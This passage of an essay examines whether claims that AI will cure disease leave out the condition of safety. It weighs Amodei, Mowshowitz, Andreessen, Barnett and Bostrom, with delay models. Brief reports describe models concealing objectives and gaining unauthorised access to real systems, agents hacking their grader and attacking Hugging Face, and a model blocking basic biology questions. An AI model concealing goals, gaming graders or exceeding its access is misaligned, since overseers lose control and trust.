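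In January 2026 Amodei filled much of that gap with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on risk that was also long and meant for general readers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read in *Fortune*, though more for the remedies than the warnings. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, linked to a summary on X with 3 million views, more than the 2.45 million for NIK's post about cured diseases. View counts are a poor measure of what people take in, but these two give no sign that only hopeful claims reach a wide audience.

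Mowshowitz complained that the risk essay was too mild. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where Mowshowitz would write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," he argued, and it makes it easy for people who would rather not listen to avoid doing so. He noted that the summary with 3 million views mainly presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

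The two essays treat uncertainty differently. In 2024 Amodei chose a concrete picture of the benefits over a heavily hedged one. In 2026 he wrote of his warnings that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He admits in both essays that he could be wrong, and in the second he also writes that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than it was in 2023. Still, a reader of both will probably picture the cures more clearly than the catastrophe.

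The prospectus has a similar imbalance in its grammar. Its warning about existential risk is in the passive voice, as Mowshowitz complained, but its sentence about cures is in the active voice, with the founders as the subject. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes them as writing "we believe that AI will" speed up medical progress.

Mowshowitz's further charge, that Anthropic is downplaying the danger, is harder to sustain. Nolan reports that the company says in its filing that concern about humanity's survival exists even "within our organization". The company also admits that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security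 tests. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the founders, in the same letter that contains the promise about cures, also warn that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good".

The filing's length does not show how well it informs the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing presents each harm as a risk to Anthropic. It even lists the company's public statements about risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, who runs a register of harms from AI, found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of human skills not at all. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for the people who suffer these harms but do not own shares.

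Few members of the public will read 69,800 words of risk factors, but many saw the headlines, and *Fortune*, Axios and the Associated Press all led with the danger to humanity. Non-specialists, including the singer Sheryl Crow, had already joined the discussion. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) says fears of extinction broke "containment" in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

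The complaint about unequal reach was therefore reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. A narrower version still holds, because a person can hear both that AI will cure cancer and that it might kill everyone without ever learning that the first depends on avoiding the second. She may take them as the opinions of two rival camps, or as two things that will happen one after the other. Wide coverage of the warnings doesn't supply the missing condition unless someone explains how the two claims are connected.

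### Claims that retreat when tested

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman studied how beliefs survive criticism and contrary evidence in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011). In their terms, an immunizing strategy is an argument that someone brings in from outside a belief system to protect it from either. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief system. Much of their material comes from pseudoscience.

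Suppose cancer is still killing millions of people in 2036. An advocate who promised that AI would cure it now says that governments delayed and reckless companies cut corners, so nobody ever built AI properly. If the advocate had never mentioned that condition before, this is an immunizing strategy, because it rescues the promise by changing it after the result is known. Critics say that the public then never learns from a failed prediction, because the advocate can make the next one just as boldly.

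A condition stated from the start is fair if people can check whether it was met without looking at the cancer statistics. They can easily do this for "if regulators approve effective drugs within a year", but not for "if managed well" or "if we do this right". Vague conditions like these look more honest than conditions added later, but they can protect a prediction from being proved wrong just as well.

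Amodei's 2024 essay is easier to test than the slogans. It times its predictions from the arrival of powerful AI, which it defines by a list of abilities such as working alone for weeks. It says that cuts of 95 per cent or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths "seem possible". People could disagree about whether powerful AI had arrived, and "seem possible" is a weak claim, but a critic would at least know what to measure. The essay's general disclaimer, that everything in it "could very easily be wrong", may spare Amodei some blame if his predictions fail, but evidence can still refute them.

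The boldest version of the claim is the easiest to refute. In his November video for investors, Amodei gave four kinds of illness "less than a decade", and he did not start that period from the arrival of powerful AI. By the end of 2036 anyone will be able to see whether he was right. The charge that the claim can't be refuted makes sense only if someone makes the bold claim and then retreats from it. The public record contains hardly any such retreats by the heads of AI companies, so for now the charge is mostly about what advocates might say later. When Amodei addressed the gap between promise and result in August 2026, he said that the companies had not delivered, which is roughly the opposite of protecting the claim from refutation.

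### The same slippage in warnings

People who warn of catastrophe also drop conditions. A well-known example is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. The title states a condition, so in that respect it is more careful than "AI will cure cancer". But the thesis in the book's introduction adds the condition that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and have something like today's understanding of AI. People who read only the cover will therefore miss that the full thesis leaves open whether better methods might one day make superintelligence safe.

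Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the full sentence is near the start of the book and that they mean it literally. They also think researchers are nowhere near a method that would work, so the missing condition would almost certainly hold for anyone who builds superintelligence soon. This is a reasonable defence, because dropping a condition that is almost certain to hold distorts a claim very little. An optimist who is almost certain that AI will be safe could make the same defence. In both cases, its strength depends on an estimate that the slogan leaves out. The "if" that remains on the cover does at least serve as a call to action, since the book's remedy is for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

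In a passage of his 2026 essay that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei accuses pessimists of a deeper version of the same fault. He says that their predictions of inevitable destruction rest on a vague argument about incentives that "masks many hidden assumptions". His main example is the assumption that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal and nothing else. If the argument did depend on that assumption, "everyone dies" would be a conditional claim stated without its condition.

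Yudkowsky's answer, which Mowshowitz also quotes, is that the argument never needed the AI to have a single goal. Writers describe a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because one goal is simpler to explain, but one that wanted a hundred things would produce the same results. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with many aims would still have reason to seek it. This answers Amodei's example fairly well. But the conclusion that everyone dies also requires that training fails to instil goals people could live with and that nobody manages to stop the system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those steps at length, whereas Amodei thinks such an outcome is plausible but not inevitable.

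Reporters drop the conditions from warnings about AI, much as they do from promises. Anthropic's sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" concerned AI that companies build and run without appropriate safeguards. Mills lists the risk without that condition. Nolan also omits it from the opening of her article, but later explains that the danger arises particularly when people misuse AI, weaponize it or let it act with great autonomy.

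The Center for Humane Technology's episode has the same problem. Javorsky called her paper *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*, and in the interview she argues mostly about which approach would save lives fastest. But the episode's title is a flat prediction that superintelligence won't cure cancer. By the end, Harris calls superintelligence a "genie that's actually not going to give the cancer treatments".

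Mowshowitz concedes that some people who warn about AI have overreached, and he counts the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as a mistake, but he thinks most people who give such warnings have been "extraordinarily restrained". Yet he makes his own warning hard to refute when he writes that if AI does not get out of control, "it will be because we acted wisely and stopped it from happening". Both a disaster and the absence of one would then confirm his view. An optimist who blames every missing cure on bad management is just as hard to refute. Mowshowitz could make his warning testable by saying in advance which precautions he thinks are necessary, and how capable AI would have to become without them, and without disaster, before he admitted that he was wrong.

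## The defence that the conditions are stated or understood

Someone who promises a cure without mentioning safety may be talking the way people normally talk. She may have set out the condition at length elsewhere, or left it out because she thinks hope does more good than caution. Her defenders can make each of these points and add that critics often accuse the wrong people of making motte-and-bailey arguments.

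### Conditions that go without saying

According to this defence, a speaker who says "AI will cure disease" means "unless something goes terribly wrong", as people always do when they talk about the future. A woman who says "I will be there at six" is likewise assuming that the train will run. If it breaks down and she arrives at seven, her friends do not feel misled.

The defender can say that the woman's claim was conditional on an unstated assumption she shared with her listener. This explains the case better than saying that she made a false claim and had a good excuse, and it fits Edgington's view that a conditional is a commitment made under a supposition. Philosophers of language call the assumptions that speaker and hearer both take for granted the common ground of a conversation, and a claim that relies on them is conditional in effect, whatever its grammar. Stating the condition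 can even mislead, since "I will be there at six if the train runs" suggests that she has heard about a strike.

The train example works because her friends can easily guess what she is assuming. A television viewer who hears that AI will cure cancer may fill in "if the research keeps going well" or "if the trials succeed", but nothing in the sentence suggests alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An audience of AI safety researchers would automatically supply "if we survive", so the claim can be harmless shorthand at their conference and still mislead television viewers.

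A commuter can also leave out "if the train runs" because everyone expects it to run. If trains fail one day in a hundred, a friend who forgets about breakdowns overestimates the chance of a punctual arrival by about 1 per cent. Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. If that catastrophe would rule out the cures, a listener who forgets about it overestimates the chance of a cure by between a ninth and a third. A commuter whose train was that likely to fail would warn her friends that she might not arrive on time.

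Some people think AI will almost certainly be safe, and others think current methods cannot make it safe, so the assumption that AI will be safe isn't common ground. A speaker who leaves it unstated treats an open question as settled, and listeners who don't know about the dispute have no reason to object. The defence works best for a speaker who sincerely thinks safety is nearly assured and is talking to people who agree.

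### Conditions on record elsewhere

Amodei has stated the conditions in writing more often than his critics tend to allow. He wrote "if everything goes right" near the top of *Machines of Loving Grace*, and returned to the condition in passing, writing that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything" and later that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". His January 2026 essay on the dangers also reached people who would never read all of it, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened with his warning that superhuman AI could do damage on the scale of civilisation unless people intervened quickly.

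Amodei (2026) put the benefit and the condition in the same paragraph of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September. He wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", and three sentences later that it could be the latest of many technological miracles if "carefully wielded". The next paragraph is about the risks, and he links to both of his earlier essays.

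Whether a condition in one text qualifies a claim in another depends on whether we are asking what the speaker believes or what a listener learns. Everything Amodei has published is evidence of what he believes, and nobody who reads it could think that he hides his worries. But a listener learns about the condition only if she comes across it or the speaker points her to it. Lawyers do this in contracts by naming the other document whose terms apply, and an essay with links does something similar. A sentence spoken in a video doesn't direct the listener to the condition, and a stranger's caption on X is even less likely to.

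A reader who looks for the condition may also find it attached to a different forecast. In 2024 Amodei counted his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he wrote of "the next" five to ten, so the shorter timetable in his November investor video was not just a mistake in speaking. The two forecasts agree if powerful AI is arriving about now, as he thought possible in 2024, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

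Amodei largely put the two halves of his conditional claim in separate long essays, which adds to the difficulty, though someone who has read both can put them together. The defence still has some force for him because he published his conditions before he made his boldest claims. It would have much less force for a speaker who published a careful statement only after critics had complained.

### The case for vivid hope

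Amodei said little about AI's benefits before 2024, partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist. He also thought that talking about risks achieved more, because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He disliked how some company leaders talked about advanced AI, like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought that science-fiction trappings such as uploaded minds made the claims seem unreal. He wrote the essay despite these concerns because he believed there had to be "something we're fighting for". He argued that fear motivates people, but "we need hope as well".

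Rudolf and Florence make a similar case in their Effective Altruism Forum post, *Positive visions for AI*. They complain that visions of what AI could do for people shrank as the technology came closer. Safety researchers focused on avoiding extinction, policy specialists did not want to look weird, and the leading companies turned to products. That left optimism to the "effective accelerationists", who in their view treat the usefulness of innovation as a law of nature and show no curiosity about exceptions. They also fear that gloomy predictions may help cause the outcomes they describe, partly because AI models learn from what people write about AI.

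People plausibly work harder for a future they can picture. Neither Amodei nor the two bloggers offers evidence of how much harder, but even if they are right, this is mainly an argument against hedges and abstraction. A condition can be as concrete as the benefit, and it can be as short as "carefully wielded."

Rudolf and Florence themselves show that a writer can keep stating the conditions for AI's benefits without making those benefits less vivid or appealing. They imagine household robots, a tutor for every child and AI negotiators that find a compromise between two countries that would otherwise have fought. They expect another leap in human welfare if people can control AI systems and give society good incentives, but they doubt that abundance alone would make the world happy, because politics and conflict could still prevent that. Near the end they discuss extinction, totalitarian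 propaganda and the loss of human friendship.

They fail to mention the condition about safety once, when they discuss death. They call death a moral tragedy for the more than 50 million people a year who die against their will, and write that medicine can in the limit cure every cause of it and that we should get there "as fast as possible". Leaving out the condition makes it easy to argue that any delay kills people. The passage is one of the most emotional in the post, which probably contributed to the omission.

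If Amodei is right that markets will bring most of the benefits and that human choices mostly affect the risks, hope is useful because it gives people a reason to reduce the risks. But a reader who is inspired by the cures and never learns that they depend on reducing the risks may reasonably decide to cheer for faster AI development, as NIK did with the word "ACCELERATE".

### When the charge is misplaced

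People in the effective altruism movement have faced the motte-and-bailey accusation themselves. Critics say they hold the extreme doctrine that everyone must be impartial between all beings in everything they do, and retreat under pressure to the truism that it is good to do more good. Defenders reply that the movement has been asking people to act on the truism all along, and that it is worth promoting because most people agree with it and then ignore it. They say the critics largely invented the extreme doctrine.

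This defence supplies two tests of whether a speaker has retreated to a modest claim. She has not if she would be content for others to agree with that claim alone and her view does not need the bold claim that critics attribute to her.

The defence easily holds for a charity that describes good futures so that people will work towards them. The charity wants readers to believe that AI will bring great benefits if they help to make it safe, because that gives them a reason to help. Saying that the benefits will come anyway would weaken its appeal, because nobody would need to volunteer. It would be tempted to drop the condition mainly when fundraising, if donors turned out to give more for a certain cure than for a possible one.

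For an AI developer, the answer depends on what the claim is for. One purpose may be to explain why the developer builds AI at all. Amodei argued in September that holding back would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. The argument about benefits requires only a good chance of cures, and the argument about authoritarian powers doesn't depend on cures. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. Someone who believes that should welcome the whole public adopting the conditional claim.

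However, a developer that cites the cures as a reason to reject safety rules needs the unconditional claim that AI will bring the cures. If the cures depend on safety, they are a reason to support any rule that makes AI much safer and causes only a short delay.

Investor pitches are harder to judge. Anthropic put the modest claim, with its "if managed well", in the prospectus, so the company evidently accepts that investors may believe no more than that. The sale also doesn't seem to need a promise of cures. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business was already very profitable, though competition might eliminate the profits.

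Investors also have an unusual reason to accept a claim that leaves out its condition. Someone choosing between shares and bonds can ignore the outcome in which AI kills everybody, because both would be worthless, but a voter deciding how strictly to regulate AI cannot. Even investors have to consider smaller dangers, since an accident that led to lawsuits or a ban would make the shares fall sharply without affecting the bonds. Anthropic's investor video was also on the open internet, where voters could watch it.

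Both tests have the weakness that they turn on what would satisfy a speaker, and she can always say that she is satisfied.

### Acting as if the condition might fail

Conduct is harder to fake. Someone who really thinks her train may be cancelled will check the timetable, leave early or arrange a lift. A speaker who really thinks AI may turn out unsafe should likewise be giving something up to make it safer.

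In his September essay, Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him that companies must slow down the improvement of their models. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. He feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them and launched an attack, unrelated to their task, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

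In 2023, he had seen little point in a slowdown. Models were then so weak, he wrote, that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thought that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. The argument also reached general readers through reports such as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

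Amodei does not put a number on "greatly", but the increase would not have to be large to justify a delay. With the invented figures from the accelerationists' argument, where human researchers would beat cancer without AI in 50 years, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it raises the chance of safe AI from 0.78 to 0.80, and a two-year delay if it raises the chance from about 0.76 to 0.80.

His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei reported in November that they had started work.

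All this is good evidence that Amodei means his condition seriously, but it also undermines the comparison with the train. A speaker can leave a condition unsaid when everybody expects it to hold, and Amodei has spent months explaining why this one might not. Speakers who show convincingly that they fear unsafe AI therefore have a weaker claim that safety was too obvious a condition to state.

However, someone can call for a slowdown without giving up much. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so his willingness to accept it is little evidence of what he would give up if he slowed down alone. Stratechery dismissed the proposal as unrealistic and mostly a bid for political control of AI.

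On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought that the company's business interests had won. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language, and that Anthropic would revise parts of it. Mowshowitz found this inadequate, particularly on the power to block models, because he thinks the government must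 be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered him two days later in a long post on X. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post had more than 800,000 views. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's response to them.

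| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team and $500 billion of computing deals. It spends heavily on speeding up AI research, and its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. | These are ordinary business, and they predate his call for pacing. |
| The third version of its safety policy drops the promise to slow or stop alone if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. A weaker framework beside it has no binding rules on internal use of models. | The company needs the flexibility. |
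| It told Congress that hacking by Claude was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which it later walked back. It remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". It circulated the draft bill. | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility. |

Amodei also gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. According to Constantin, the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it shared them only with a few partners that were defending against such attacks. Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The list also included support for California's AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons and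 a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Amodei's broader defence was the "race to the top", the idea that a company which builds AI responsibly can push its rivals to meet its standards, and can push much harder if it is at the frontier. On that theory, the chips and the computing deals serve safety too, but a company that cared only about winning would buy the same chips. He conceded in November that there is "a real tension" here, because being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

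Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were real and costly, though he thought that legitimate considerations other than safety had forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases. The Mythos delay is the most persuasive example, since the company had a finished product and rivals close behind. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a hostile pseudonymous critique, describes a strategy that includes some caution of this kind, in which Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pauses for alignment research. CA23 objects that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead to use for the pause.

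Calvin's strongest point is about the safety policy. A promise to stop if safety cannot be shown turns the condition "if AI is built safely" into a rule of conduct, and Anthropic gave that promise up. In its place, Amodei's November essay says that he believes AI can be built safely and that if the company ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Outsiders cannot check what a company believes, but they could check whether it followed a rule that named the test results on which it would stop, especially with evaluators already on site.

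## The view that the benefits do not depend on solving safety

Some advocates say that AI will cure disease, and they repeat the claim without adding conditions when asked about the dangers. Some of them think that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that AI would do people a lot of good even if nobody fully controlled it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued instead that the benefits could justify a large risk of human extinction.

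### Andreessen's case for speed

The popular statement of this view comes from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he promises every child an endlessly patient tutor, predicts faster economic growth with higher wages, and says AI will let people take on challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He calls developing AI a moral obligation.

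Marc Andreessen thinks the fear of extinction is a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He complains that people who disagree cannot say what would falsify their belief. He also expects AI to reach everybody, as cars and phones did, because companies make the most money by selling to everybody. He accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, but he would rely on existing laws and AI-based defences. His greatest fear is that China will get ahead in AI.

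Andreessen's argument that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will is a weak reason to dismiss the risks. A chess program isn't alive either, and it still beats people who are trying to win. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, called it a "bait-and-switch" because Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he discusses the benefits and as mere code when he discusses the risks.

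Andreessen does attach one condition, writing that AI's progress will accelerate "if we let it". His manifesto that October repeats the phrase in a passage that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reprints, which says that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The manifesto also calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) highlighted those words.

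Amodei says AI will bring its benefits if people are careful, and Andreessen says it will if they get out of the way. Andreessen's condition is just as vague and will be just as hard to test unless he says now which rules are blocking which cures.

Andreessen has kept to this position as his influence has grown. By June 2026 he was advising the US president as a member of a science and technology council, according to *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an announcement by the think tank CSIS of an interview with him. In his firm's summary of that interview, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), he warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. A month earlier he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he expected AI's long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive (*Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, 2026).

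He is more cautious about timing. In an April interview, Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change to come faster than it will. According to his firm's notes to a rebroadcast, his reason was that the reality of 8 billion people is messy. His business partner Ben Horowitz sounds less patient. On a16z's show, Horowitz said, "We're going to cure cancer," and promised an end to traffic deaths and to poverty "as we know it."

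### Barnett on the costs of delay

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up and considers himself an effective altruist, makes a more careful case. He points out that people rarely base other decisions on guesses about the very distant future. Nobody would accept a ruinous war because of a calculation about the next billion years, and experts cannot agree on what a housing rule will do over the next twenty years. Delaying AI would cause harm that is near and fairly predictable, since people will keep dying of diseases that faster medical progress might have cured. The gains from caution, as many effective altruists describe them, are mostly in the far future.

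Their argument goes back to an earlier essay by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, perhaps more than 10²³ people, so even a tiny reduction in its probability would be worth more than saving billions of lives today. Barnett replies that this argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably build a civilisation of their own. That would be a disaster for the 8 billion people now alive, and he thinks we should weigh their deaths, rather than the loss of future generations, against the lives AI could save. Anyone who cares whether the civilisation is human, or who doubts that machines can be conscious, will reject this step.

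Barnett would accept some delays. He thinks it would clearly be worth waiting one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not worth waiting ten years to cut it by one.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the people alive. If AI would have saved all of them, and each death counts equally, then a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.8 percentage points. Amodei's proposal to spend an extra year or two on alignment would meet that threshold if "greatly reduce" means a cut of at least two points, which is a modest reading for someone who puts the risk at 10 to 25 per cent.

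Barnett therefore disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much a delay would improve safety, which he thinks is very little. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. The comparison assumes that people will survive AI's worst early failures and be able to learn from them.

He also doubts that AI systems with goals of their own would try to overthrow governments. He expects them to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, who would gain from the exchange. If he is right, P(B|not S) is close to P(B|S), and a speaker loses almost no accuracy by omitting the safety condition. This is the most literal version of the view that the benefits do not depend on safety, but it requires that people still have something to offer AI systems much more capable than they are.

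He also does not think society could follow Javorsky's proposal to speed up specialised medical tools and slow down everything else. He expects general-purpose agents to do far more for health than tools such as AlphaFold, and he thinks the abilities that make these agents useful also make them dangerous.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, so his latest position surprised people who knew his work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

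His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

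On these assumptions, even a 96 per cent chance of killing everybody would be worth taking. The result depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If it adds 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent. If it cures some major diseases and adds four years, the highest acceptable risk is 9 per cent, below the bottom of Amodei's range. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on ending ageing, which is a much bigger claim than curing cancer.

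Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations, including these.

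| Risk if launched today | No safety progress | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch at once | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, Amodei's lowest estimate of that risk implies no delay, and his highest implies a delay of about 2.8 years.

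Two of the assumptions strongly favour haste. One is that a year of life centuries from now counts as much as next year. When Bostrom instead discounts future years at 3 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. The other is a constant death rate of one person in 40 each year, which means a year's delay leads to about 200 million deaths, more than three times the 62 million people who actually die each year. If risk falls 10 per cent a year, some delay is worthwhile whenever the initial risk is above a threshold, which is about 19 per cent with Bostrom's death rate and about 6 per cent with the real one.

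In the paper's more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause, often for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about safety from the real system. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

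### What these speakers have to defend

None of these arguments is a motte-and-bailey doctrine. When challenged on safety, Andreessen and Barnett keep making the bold claim and give reasons for it. Bostrom, by contrast, agrees that the cures depend on avoiding catastrophe, but he factors in its probability and argues that the gamble may still be worth taking.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic. He imagines Bostrom replying to critics that he was merely working out what follows if only existing people count. Haggstrom admits that the exchange is hypothetical, and the subtitle of Bostrom's paper is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, so Bostrom has hardly hidden the restriction. Others may still leave it out when they describe his work. In *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, Clark (2026) introduced the paper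 with the headline that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

Andreessen and Barnett must defend the claim that catastrophe is unlikely, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Most conversations with current models go well, as Barnett says. But Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus concealed objectives and break-ins, which make good behaviour in ordinary conversations weaker evidence that a model has good aims.

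Bostrom must defend the claim that the benefits outweigh the risk. The usual reply is that a delayed cure harms only some people, while extinction kills everyone. The break-even figure of 0.8 percentage points already accounts for this difference in numbers, but it leaves out future generations, and including them changes the answer enormously. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. It also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is worrying if a few company heads make the decision.

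Haggstrom objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

### Pierson's choice

In Bostrom's model, people who are old or ill should usually want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and well. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has as much reason as almost anyone her age to want a quick cure, but she would rather wait. She explained why in her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was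 diagnosed at 45. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries, which ended her chance of bearing children naturally.

Part of her reason is that she doubts AI will cure cancer soon, given how slowly researchers can collect medical data. On this point she disagrees with Bostrom about the facts, which doesn't show that he has misjudged what patients want. But she also writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only effect, and that its other effects are arriving too fast for society to make sure they are good. Transformer quotes her conclusion that she will wait "a little longer for a cure" so that people do not lose "the things that make cancer worth curing".

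Her example of unreadiness is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use it to develop biological weapons, so it blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Anthropic had imposed the first restriction itself, because it did not yet have a way to answer cancer researchers' questions without helping someone build a weapon. Andreessen could still call this a case of caution holding up medicine.

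## The view that safety alone would not deliver the benefits

In *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine*, Thomas (2024) describes a late-night talk show about AI safety. Sceptics and enthusiasts disagreed about nearly everything until one panellist declared, "AI will cure cancer," and the rest agreed. Thomas complains that such enthusiasm ignores how the medical system works.

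An advocate who falls back on "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" still leaves out conditions, because safety is only one of many. In the invented figures from earlier, safe AI led to a cure only half the time. People who think safety alone would not deliver the benefits want to know what prevents a cure in the other half.

Emilia Javorsky, the physician who wants specialised medical tools instead of superintelligence, makes the fullest case. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) examines each obstacle to curing cancer and concludes that most are not caused by a shortage of intelligence. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet annual drug approvals have stayed flat for decades.

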